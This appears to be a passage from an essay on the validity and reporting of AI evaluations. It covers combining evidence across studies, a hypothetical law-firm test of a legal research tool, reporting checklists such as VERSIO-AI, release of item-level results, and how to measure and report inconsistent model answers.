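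Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and "Warr" means that an inference has enough evidence for its intended use. Even if C₁ and C₂ each have enough evidence, the combined inference that goes through C₁ and then C₂ may not.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions about supplied texts correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. These findings don't show that nearly all the reviewed drafts are sound. The tool might also overlook an important case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers' instructions might not tell them to search for missing cases. A fifth of the final memos would then be seriously defective, even though both findings are true.

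Multiplying 90% by 99% gives 89%, which isn't an estimate of anything the firm cares about. *Measurement Without Validity* does multiply the shares of valid signal that remain after successive stages of an evaluation. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, then 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Those percentages are at least shares of the same notional quantity, and the calculation usefully shows that losses can build up. William Caban, who wrote the paper, presents the calculation as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and could not put a number on the last stage for any of the benchmarks he examined.

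Before joining two studies, Reynolds would compare five things at the point where the conclusion of one becomes the starting point of the other:

- The object is whatever the researchers evaluated. A bare model, a research tool built on it, and a memo that a lawyer has corrected are three different objects.
- The population is the rule that decides which cases count. Short, self-contained questions and a firm's real requests may both go by the name "legal tasks".
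- The conditions include the prompts, databases and instructions to reviewers.
- The outcome is what the researchers recorded, such as correct answers, defects in drafts or harm to clients.
- The period covers the dates and the version of the system.

If one of these differs, the combined claim needs separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter. Even if they all match, the assumptions behind the two studies have to be compatible, and the combined claim has to reflect the uncertainty in both, including any that comes from shared test questions or related models.

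Some invented numbers show how a perfect match can mislead. A system with a high benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts in 100, and one with a low score produces 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts one remaining defect from the high scorer and four from the low scorer. But if the high scorer mostly leaves out relevant cases, which are hard to notice, reviewers might catch only 6 of its 10 defects. If the low scorer mostly invents citations, which are easy to check, they might catch 39 of its 40. Four defects would then remain from the high scorer and one from the low scorer, the reverse of the predicted order.

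In general, the probability of the final memo's state given the benchmark score is P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), where B is the benchmark score, D is the state of the draft, Z is the state of the final memo, and the sum is over the draft's possible states *d*. The average catch rate gives only P(Z | D). It can safely replace P(Z | D, B) if, among drafts in the same state, what reviewers catch doesn't depend on the benchmark score.

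Kane already required a complete and coherent argument with support for every assumption, so someone could object that all this adds nothing to Kane's work. Reynolds largely concedes this, and says that Kane's framework has room for assumptions about how studies fit together. The reply is that Kane's warning about the weakest link assumes the links form a chain, which is often in doubt in AI because separate organisations produce the evidence and someone else assembles it later. That is a reasonable defence of a checklist, but not of a new theory. Reynolds has not shown that evaluators who use the checklist make fewer mistakes, and recommends a study to find out.

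Companies made this mistake when they advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) on the grounds that the tools drew on authoritative databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for each.

### A worked example from legal research

Reynolds gives an example, with hypothetical results, of a firm of employment lawyers in Ontario. A developer reports that its model scores highly on legal reasoning questions with supplied texts. The firm is considering a tool built on that model for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The tool searches the firm's legal database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer then checks line by line.

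The firm tests one fixed version of the tool on 200 past requests of each kind. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the legal authorities that each memo must cite. The tool drafts every memo twice, once normally and once after the testers put similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two versions. A memo is defective if it omits a listed authority, cites a passage that doesn't support the point, or cites a source that can't be found.

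The firm also sets its pass mark in advance. A use passes if the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are defective, and if no citation that can't be traced to a source remains after review. It fails if such a citation remains or if the firm can be 95% confident that the defect rate is above 3%. Otherwise, the result is unresolved.

| Hypothetical test | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | Citations leading nowhere after review | Verdict |
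| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Termination clause, normal search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 2 | Failed |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 3 | Failed |

The unresolved result is close to the limit, since two defects in 200 cases are compatible with a true rate as high as 3.11%. The firm could collect more cases of that kind, but it couldn't pool them with the normal searches to get under the limit.

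None of this shows whether the developer's benchmark was informative. The firm tested one tool with one benchmark score, so it can't tell whether tools with higher scores make fewer mistakes. To find out, it would have to test several different systems on the same requests. For the firm's decision, the local study replaces the benchmark. If the study had tested whether benchmark scores predict defects, the two pieces of evidence could have formed a chain. They could also have supported the same claim independently, which Reynolds calls convergence.

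### Choosing the broadest supported claim

The firm could decide what to say about its results as follows.

1. Write down the most useful claim, including the object, population, conditions, outcome and period. "The tool is reliable for employment law" leaves most of these out. A testable version is that over the next six months, fewer than 3% of the memos that this version drafts and the firm's lawyers review will be defective, for both kinds of request.
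2. List the inferences. One runs from the benchmark to drafts on the firm's requests, and another from drafts to reviewed memos. Others run from the sampled requests to similar ones, from one kind of request to the other, and from this version to later ones.
3. Note what evidence each inference has and who could supply more. Only the developer can describe the model's training and testing in detail, and only the firm can sample its own requests and observe its own reviewers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar division for regulators, in which providers give evidence of capabilities and known limitations and the organisations using a system justify its use in their own setting.
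4. Look for differences that could make an inference fail, and test the likeliest. The firm did this by adding irrelevant cases to the search results.
5. Compare the five fields wherever one study is supposed to continue another. The benchmark and the firm's study differ in all five, so the benchmark drops out of the argument.
6. Remove whatever lacks support and keep the rest. The claim loses notice periods, which failed, and later versions, which nobody tested. It keeps similar termination-clause requests, because the firm sampled real ones. Limiting the claim to the 200 tested requests would understate the result.

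People can abuse the last step, since almost any failed claim will pass if they narrow it enough. The firm named its two kinds of request before the test, so it can fairly report them separately. If it afterwards searched the notice-period requests, where the claim failed, for a group that happened to do well, it would need to test that group on new requests.

The firm also can't claim that the tool improves its research, because it didn't compare the tool with lawyers working without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises that even after such a comparison, researchers should avoid writing "AI causes improvement" without specifying what the participants used, which effect the study estimated and when it took place.

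The firm could write: "We tested this version of the tool on past requests from our own files, with line-by-line review by a lawyer. On the enforceability of termination clauses, 1 of 200 reviewed memos was defective, and we expect a rate below 3% on similar requests as long as the tool and the review procedure stay the same. On notice periods, 18 of 200 were defective, and the tool did not meet our standard. We have not established how well the tool performs when its search returns many irrelevant cases."

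## Recording which system was tested, how and when

The law firm could limit its claim to "this version of the tool" because it knew which version it had tested, but readers of published evaluations often don't know. If a paper reports only that "ChatGPT" got 60% of the questions right, readers can't tell which system the result applies to, and a few years later even the researchers may not remember which one they used or be able to find out.

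### What to record

A report should give the exact version of the model, in the form its provider uses, such as "gpt-5.4-mini" or "claude-opus-4-7". A family name isn't enough, since Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet came out on the same day but differ noticeably in capability. A product name is even less precise. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of published papers, 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 counted as tests of GPT-3.5 or something older, but only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others wrote "ChatGPT" with no version, so readers can't tell whether a mistake was made by a model from 2023 or one from 2026.

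Benchmarks have versions too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. More precisely, the score is GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of a family of related benchmarks. Another model's score on a different benchmark in that family would come from a different test, so the two scores would not be directly comparable.

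Readers can use the test date to work out which better models were already available, and therefore how broadly a conclusion about AI could apply. The date matters even when the conclusion is about a single model version, because a provider can change how it serves a model without renaming it. The paper's publication date and the model's release date are poor substitutes. Gringras and Salahshoor could check the full text of 4,757 papers for a test date. They found one in 18.4% of them, and later papers were no more likely to give one than earlier papers.

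Evaluators should record the access route, which is the app, programming interface or hosting company through which they reached the model. An app may add its own instructions and tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that hosting companies may also limit how much text a model can take in, or store its parameters less precisely to save computing power. The host can therefore cause a low score. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, or readers may mistake a refusal for an inability.

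If a report omits the prompt, readers can't tell whether a model lacked the answer or misread the request. They also need to know whether the prompt included worked examples. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes published scores for OLMo 2, a small open model. Of the nine capability scores it lists, three came from prompts without examples and six from prompts with three to fifteen, and no benchmark has a score of both kinds. The model scored 85.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, so that result isn't comparable with another model's score from a prompt without any.

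Many current models can work through a problem at length before answering, and users can often turn this reasoning mode off or set how much effort it uses. If a report doesn't mention the mode, readers may assume that a model can't solve a problem when it only failed to solve it with a quick answer. They may also expect the lower-effort default setting to match a score achieved at the highest effort. Among 524 full texts that tested models with such a mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Among abstracts, which are all that many people read, the share was 2.2%.

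If a report omits which tools a model had, readers may underestimate or overestimate the model. They may think it can't answer questions about a recent law when it only lacked web search, or that it knew a benchmark's answers when it found them online. Only 5.6% of the papers that tested models capable of using tools reported whether the model had any. For agents, the report also needs to describe the surrounding software, which can determine how many steps the agent may take and what it sees after an error. Without this description, readers may blame the model for the software's faults or credit it for what the software did.

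A report should say how many times the model tried each item and how the evaluator combined the results. If an item counts as passed when at least one of five tries succeeds, readers who take the score for an average will expect too much of a single answer. The International Network notes that answers still vary even when evaluators set the "temperature", which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests for processing. Evaluators who assume that one run is enough at this setting will miss that variation.

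A report should include the scoring metric and the answer key or marking guide. If a language model marked the answers, the report should identify that model and show how often it agreed with human markers on a sample. Otherwise, readers can mistake a change in the marking for a change in the tested model. Comparisons between models should use the same marking rules, but prompts may reasonably differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do.

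Finally, readers need something to compare a score with. A score of 10% may be strong if experts get 12% on the same test, but weak if they get 95%. Writers who call a model "below expert level" should say who the experts were, how many took part, and how much time and what reference material they had. If the experts could look things up and the model couldn't, part of the gap in scores comes from the test conditions.

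### How much reports leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor also found that only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) disclosed every setting relevant to their main model, such as reasoning mode, prompting, tools and surrounding software. The share rose from 0.6% of papers from 2023 to 3% of those from early 2026, but it was zero among 705 papers on education and 84 on law.

This test is strict because a paper fails it by omitting a single setting. Papers disclosed prompting strategy more often than any other setting, in 71.9% of full texts. The researchers used a language model to read the papers and could cover only about a quarter of them in full. Medicine and education made up a larger share of that quarter than of the rest. Some papers that never mention tools probably didn't use any, but their readers have to guess.

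Papers in leading journals do better at reporting the easier items. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers that top-ranked journals published on medical uses of language models. Of these, 96.9% gave the model version, 50.9% gave the date of the test, and 49.1% gave the exact prompt, but only 6.3% stated whether the model could access the web.

The problem extends beyond academic papers. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from sources such as leaderboards and company reports. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6%. Contributors may have left out some settings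 when they copied results into the shared database, so evaluators may have originally published more than these figures suggest.

Missing settings also make disagreements hard to resolve. When several organisations had reported on the same measurement, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts, different hosts or mistakes might explain much of that, but nobody can tell which without a record of how each organisation ran the test.

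### How far settings can move a score

Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, to illustrate how much a score could depend on which system is tested and how. They start from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, averaged over 25 runs. They then apply nine downgrades, including less reasoning, a cheaper model, simpler surrounding software and fewer tools, and multiply the score each time by the fraction they expect to remain. The result is an estimated score of 9.9%, about 12.3% of the original.

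That 9.9% is an estimate, not a measured score. Only three of the nine steps come from actual results on this benchmark, and each also changes the model, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4, then to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those three steps alone lower the score to about 34%, and the older models might account for the whole drop. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the other six steps from the nearest published experiments. Their figure for tools relies on a comparison between models from two different companies.

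Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the settings act independently. Good software around a model may partly make up for less reasoning, which would make the combined loss smaller. The illustration is therefore not a guide to the loss from any one setting.

Gringras and Salahshoor cite more direct evidence that settings matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed performance much more than differences between model versions did. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the random seed, the prompt format and even the hardware could change which models ranked highest in mathematical reasoning. A report that names only the model may therefore omit the main cause of its result.

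### What the reporting standards require

Several groups have turned this advice into checklists. Gringras and Salahshoor propose one called VERSIO-AI for papers that test a named language model on an applied task. Its current version has 13 items:

1. The exact model version
2. The provider and method of access
3. The dates of access or testing
4. The model's place in its family (such as the small or the large version) and the reason for choosing it
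5. Whether the paper's claims are about the frontier, models in ordinary use or one tier of model, and whether the tested model fits that description
6. What the model is compared with, including the version of any comparison system
7. Whether reasoning mode was on
8. The reasoning effort or budget
9. Tools and retrieval of documents
10. Surrounding software, and the structure of any exchange with several turns
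11. The prompting strategy
12. Sampling settings, such as temperature, and the number of runs per item
13. Whether the conclusion matches the evidence, with caveats suited to a positive or negative result

A paper that tested only gpt-5.4-mini would fail item 5 if it presented its result as a finding about frontier models, but could pass if it presented the result as one about models in ordinary use. The list has no separate item for scoring, so evaluators who follow it should add one.

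Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers without peer review if they fail item 1, 5 or 7. Meeting these three would take about two sentences in a typical paper. However, the checklist's separate explanatory document lists items 1 and 3 as the grounds for rejection, and the two versions have not been reconciled. There is a good case for including the test date in the final list of grounds, because reporting it takes only a few words and the audit showed how much uncertainty a missing date creates. Item 5 requires an editor's judgement, so it may suit peer review better than an automatic check.

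Other standards cover different kinds of work. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues published REFORMS, a checklist for any science that uses machine learning. EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues, are short summaries that developers would publish wherever people can get a model. Evaluation Cards, a separate project from Reuel and colleagues, assembles records automatically from existing databases. NIST's draft AI 800-2 and the International Network's guidance are for people who run automated tests.

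| Standard | Main audience | What it asks for or collects | Does it cover interpretation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERSIO-AI, by Gringras and Salahshoor | Researchers testing a named model | The 13 items above | Yes, in items 5 and 13 |
| REFORMS, by Kapoor and colleagues | Scientists using machine learning | 32 items on the study as a whole | Yes, with questions on limitations and how far findings generalise |
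| EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | Developers releasing a model | Languages and media tested; the ability, benchmark, metric and prompting behind each score; safety results | Only by naming the ability each benchmark is meant to measure |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Readers comparing published results | Details of the benchmark, the test run and the model | Partly, by flagging missing settings, the source of a score and conflicting results |
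| AI 800-2 draft, by NIST | Technical staff running benchmarks | Practices for choosing objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting results | Yes, in a practice on qualified claims |
| Guidance by the International Network | Outside evaluators using existing tests | Version, provider, code, prompts, settings and full logs | No |

An EvalCard has no separate field for the test date, tools or number of tries. It also lists "Reasoning" beside a benchmark score without requiring evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning.

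NIST's AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The International Network's guidance, which was complete by July according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), still links to the initial version. In November, NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. It doesn't replace AI 800-2 because it covers only uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves what people can do.

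NIST's AI 800-2 draft includes a practice called "Report Qualified Claims". According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, NIST advises evaluators to qualify their claims, state their uncertainty and avoid generalising beyond what a benchmark covers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response to the draft, asks NIST to also consider readers without technical training, since evaluation results increasingly inform certification and insurance. The request is reasonable, because insurers can't take account of a qualification that only engineers understand.

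The International Network's guidance, available on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, explicitly excludes interpretation. It does tell evaluators to report uncertainty and to define what they are measuring before they start, partly because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. But an evaluator could follow all its advice on running a test and still open the report with a claim as broad as "AI can't do tax law".

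### Releasing the answers as well as the score

A complete description of the test lets readers identify the system, but they need to see the system's answers to check the result. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that evaluators should by default release each item, the exact test conditions, the model's response and its score. Every evaluation produces these records anyway, but evaluators routinely discard them once they have the total score.

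Suppose 30 of M's 56 wrong answers on tax law concern a rule that changed after someone wrote the answer key, and M gave the up-to-date answer each time. Its score should be 87%, not 72%, but nobody could discover this from the total. With the individual answers, another researcher could find the outdated questions and mark them again, even if M's developer had since withdrawn the model.

Total scores may also not show why results improved. The position paper compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a version designed to be harder. The newer models scored markedly higher. They may have been more capable, or some may have been trained on the questions. Researchers need results for individual questions to investigate this, for instance by checking whether the gains are concentrated in questions that were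 already public.

To show that such releases are feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It stores the original question separately from the version the model received, so users can see any changes the evaluator made to the wording. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

The most serious objection to publishing questions and answers is contamination. Developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores will then overstate what models can do. For this reason, the International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private. An evaluator who needs to reuse a test could release the score for every item under a code number and let trusted outsiders inspect the text. Other researchers could then see which items models tend to get right or wrong together, though they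 couldn't check the quality of the questions.

Preparing the data also takes work, especially if every laboratory uses a different format. The OpenEval team is developing software that converts other formats into its own. The position paper treats both objections as manageable compared with the harm of relying on badly supported claims. That seems right for benchmarks whose questions are already public, because releasing the responses adds little risk. For private tests, whether to release them depends on how much longer the evaluator hopes to use the test.

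### Whether checklists change anything

We have little direct evidence that checklists change what researchers report. Ko and colleagues measured how well papers met one, but a single measurement can't show whether the checklist made any difference. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. They acknowledge that it would take a separate study to show that checklists caused any improvement. A journal could run such a study by requiring VERSIO-AI for a random half of its submissions.

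Voluntary documentation has a poor record. Reuel and colleagues write that evaluators haven't widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, because the forms take effort and teams end up duplicating each other's work. They therefore collect as much as they can automatically. But software can't recover a setting that nobody published, and the typical benchmark in their collection has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 over its past two editions, even as the number of proposed standards grew.

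If checklists do spread, they may reward people simply for filling in forms. Dhar and colleagues use the term "compliance washing" for developers who satisfy a disclosure rule with information that is incomplete, selectively positive or based on weak methods. They present this as a reason to standardise reports, but their own EvalCards are open to the same problem. Developers choose which benchmarks go on a card, so a complete-looking card could list only the tests on which a model did well.

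A form can also be accurate when the test was poor. A researcher might use a careless prompt on a cheap, outdated model, record all of this, and still conclude that AI fails at the task. Only items 5 and 13 in VERSIO-AI would reveal the problem, and only if a reviewer compared the conclusion with the rest of the form. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge a similar limit in their audit, which recorded whether papers described their prompting but not whether the prompting was good.

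This is a reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of quality, but the record is still worth keeping. When the form shows that the cheap model was tested, a critic can at least see why the conclusion goes too far. Journals and companies could sensibly require the few facts that nobody can recover later, such as the version, date and settings, and leave reviewers to judge whether the claim follows from them.

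### The same result reported badly and well

Here is a poor report of M's invented result on tax law:

> We tested a leading AI model on 200 tax-law questions. It scored only 72%, well short of professional standards.

"Leading" could describe dozens of models. Readers can't tell whether M was able to reason at length or search the web, and "professional standards" implies a comparison that the evaluator may never have made. A better report, with some further invented details, needs only a few more sentences:

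> From 9 to 11 November 2026, we tested M (version 2026-09-15), the cheaper of its developer's two current models, through the developer's API. We chose it because a free tax-advice service uses it. We asked M 200 four-option questions once each, with reasoning set to medium effort, the default temperature, no worked examples and no tools. Our software only sent the questions and saved the replies. A program compared each reply with an answer key that two tax lawyers had checked, and counted three replies without a clear choice as wrong. M answered 144 questions correctly (72%). Forty newly qualified tax advisers answered the same questions, also without reference material, and averaged 81%. We did not test the developer's larger model, or M with web search. The full prompt and every question, reply and score are in the online appendix.

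## Reporting inconsistent answers

In the improved report on tax law, M answers each of the 200 questions once. If the evaluator asked them again, some of the answers would probably change. Writers call this inconsistency, but they also use the word when an answer changes with the wording of the question, when two answers contradict each other, and when a model answers differently in November than it did in September. These findings have different causes and support different claims, so evaluators need to specify which one they are reporting.

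### Four findings with one name

Suppose an evaluator asks M whether a landlord can deduct the cost of replacing a boiler.

| What the evaluator changes | Example of a finding | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | M answers yes on three tries and no on two | Chance affects M's answer to this question | How steady M is on other questions |
| The wording | M answers yes to one wording and no to another | At least one answer is wrong, if both wordings mean the same thing | Whether the wording or chance made the difference |
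| The question, to a logically linked one | M answers that landlords can deduct every repair, that replacing a boiler is a repair, and that they can't deduct it | At least one of the three answers is wrong | Which one is wrong |
| The date | M answers yes in September and no in November | The answer a user gets can differ between dates | Whether the model, its sources, the law or only chance was responsible |

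Repeating the question unchanged gives a baseline for the other comparisons. If M answers yes 60% of the time however the question is phrased, asking it once in each of two wordings will produce different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the wording has no effect. The evaluator should ask the question several times in each wording and report whether the answers vary more between wordings than within one.

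Rewording a question can also change its meaning by accident. "Replacing a boiler" and "installing a new boiler" look alike, but tax rules often treat repairs and improvements differently, so a model that answers them differently may be right both times. Similarly, if the law changed in October, the September and November answers could differ and both be correct, and a model that gave the same answer throughout would be wrong in one of those months.

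### Two models that score 90%

Two models could each take the same 200 questions five times and average 90%. The steady model always gets the same 180 questions right and the same 20 wrong. The erratic model has a 90% chance of getting each question right on each try, independent of its other answers.

| Measure over five tries | Steady model | Erratic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
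| Questions right on all five tries | 90% | 59% (0.9⁵) |
| Questions right at least once | 90% | 99.999% |
| Questions right on at least three tries | 90% | 99% |

Whether the erratic model is much worse depends on how people use it, but a reader who sees only the 59% may conclude that it is. Someone who asks it five times and takes the majority answer will be right 99% of the time. Asking twice also helps, because disagreement between the two answers is a useful warning of an error. Exactly one answer will be wrong on 18% of questions, and both will be wrong on only 1%.

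Asking the steady model again doesn't help, because it repeats its mistakes. Someone who takes five identical answers as a sign of correctness will be wrong on 20 of 200 questions. But if those 20 questions all concern inheritance tax, users can rely on the model for everything else.

Real models fall between these extremes. Their errors on repeated tries are rarely independent, so a majority vote usually helps less than it does here. An evaluator who recommends voting or asking twice should test that procedure rather than calculate its benefit from the average score.

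### Why repeated tries are not new questions

An evaluator who asks 200 questions five times each gets 1,000 answers, but learns less about how a model would do on other tax questions than they would by asking 1,000 different questions. The steady model's last 800 answers, for example, only repeat its first 200.

If the evaluator drew *n* questions at random and ran the model *k* times on each, the standard error of the average score is √(B/*n* + W/(*nk*)). B is the between-question variance, or how much the model's chance of success differs across questions. W is the within-question variance, or how much its results vary when it repeats the same question. More tries per question reduce only the W term.

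For the steady model, B is 0.09 and W is 0, so the standard error is 2.1 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. For the erratic model, B is 0 and W is 0.09, so the standard error is 0.95 points and the interval runs from about 88% to 92%. An evaluator who treated all 1,000 answers as independent would report the second interval for both models, which is too narrow for the steady one.

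These margins are for generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions. The margin for benchmark accuracy, the other measure in NIST's report AI 800-3, leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The steady model's benchmark accuracy is 90% with no margin, since another run would give the same score. The erratic model's benchmark accuracy has a margin of about 2 points either way. The steady model therefore has the more certain benchmark accuracy, even though its generalized accuracy is less certain.

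NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then correctly write that one model did better on this test, but not that it is better at questions of this kind. Evaluators commonly use a shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. According to NIST, this gives a margin that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

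NIST also tried a more elaborate statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks. It estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, and it gives narrower margins of error if its extra assumptions hold. On GPQA-Diamond, a version of the science benchmark GPQA, the difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. Models and people may find different questions hard, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people. A report that a model "fails on easy questions" should therefore state who judged them easy.

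An evaluator who can collect 1,000 answers and only wants an accurate average should ask 1,000 questions once each. The standard error would be 0.95 points for either model. But to make a claim about consistency, the evaluator has to repeat questions, and so can ask fewer different ones.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Contradictions between a model's answers can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops checks for such contradictions in tasks where people can't judge individual answers, such as forecasting.

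Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't. The two figures should add up to 1, but their sum is 0.2 too high, so at least one of them is off by 0.1 or more. If the right probability of the event is 0.6, both are off by exactly 0.1. The check doesn't show which figure is further off.

Fluri and colleagues write the general rule as P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …). Here f(x) is the model's answer to question x, P is a human-verifiable relation between the questions, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy when P holds. In the example, P holds because one question is the negation of the other, and Q holds if the two probabilities add up to 1. If P holds and Q doesn't, at least one answer is wrong.

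They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants in total. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Check | What consistent answers require | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
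| Paraphrase | Different wordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts move in the only possible direction, so a predicted 100-metre world record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These percentages describe two models from 2023, and readers shouldn't compare the rows too closely. For negation, a violation is strong if the sum of the two probabilities differs from 1 by more than 0.2, so 0.7 and 0.5 would fall just short of a strong violation. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference just over 0.04 counts as strong. GPT-4 may well have been worse at Bayes' rule than at negation, but the gap between 58.8% and 10.9% exaggerates how much worse.

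Fluri and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain the results. They asked the models exactly the same question four times and compared the variation in those answers with the variation between different wordings. Chance accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations, so they can attribute most of the inconsistency to the wording.

Passing a check doesn't show that an answer is right. A model that assigns 0.5 to every event will pass the negation, paraphrase and Bayes checks, although its forecasts contain no information about the future. Passing one check also doesn't show that a model would pass the others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

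A model can fail a consistency check and still be good at its task. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human. Fluri and colleagues gave it 200,000 random positions without pawns, in which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, it recommended a blunder, and after the move its estimate of the player's chance of winning fell from 68% to zero. The researchers found up to nine times as many violations when they used a search algorithm to look for bad cases, so a violation rate also depends on how the cases were chosen.

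Fluri and colleagues say that violations are a clear sign that a model can't be trusted to be correct in high-stakes settings, and that passing the checks doesn't justify absolute trust. That is sensible. They go further when they write that simple logical failures make any forecast by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 "inherently untrustworthy". The checks show that many forecasts contained errors, but not how large the errors usually were or whether another available forecaster would have done better. The same standard would rule out chess advice from Leela, which can help a player even though Leela is sometimes inconsistent too.

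### Easy questions and strict scoring

Consistency over repeated tries matters most on tasks that people expect a model to get right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family starts with a seed question that had to be simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail the seed question at least once in four tries, so the error rates aren't estimates for easy questions in general. The other three questions are variations on the seed. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that they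 change the wording, objects or layout. Because the variations are more than rewordings, a model that counts the mugs correctly in one picture but not in another may find the second picture harder.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a family of four questions as passed only if the model answers every question correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

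The two scores are compatible, and together they imply that the best models' mistakes are concentrated in certain families. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶), and the best models did much better than that. This makes them more like the steady model than the erratic one, and it is worth finding out where their mistakes are. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbolic tasks. A firm that uses a model only for text should look at the text results before worrying about the overall figure.

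Strict scores are easy to misinterpret. In the news article *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) correctly reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed just over 92% of families, but then writes that "roughly one in thirteen easy questions" still trips it up on repeated tries. One in thirteen is the share of families it failed, and a single wrong answer out of 16 fails a family. The chance of a wrong answer to a single question was much lower, about 2% to 4% for the top five models. A report that gives the strict score should put the single-try score next to it and explain what counts as a pass.

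Kelly and colleagues present their benchmark as a measure of a model's "reliability floor", which they contrast with the ceiling that most benchmarks measure. They limited it to single questions so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. A high score is therefore little evidence that an agent built on the model would be reliable.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

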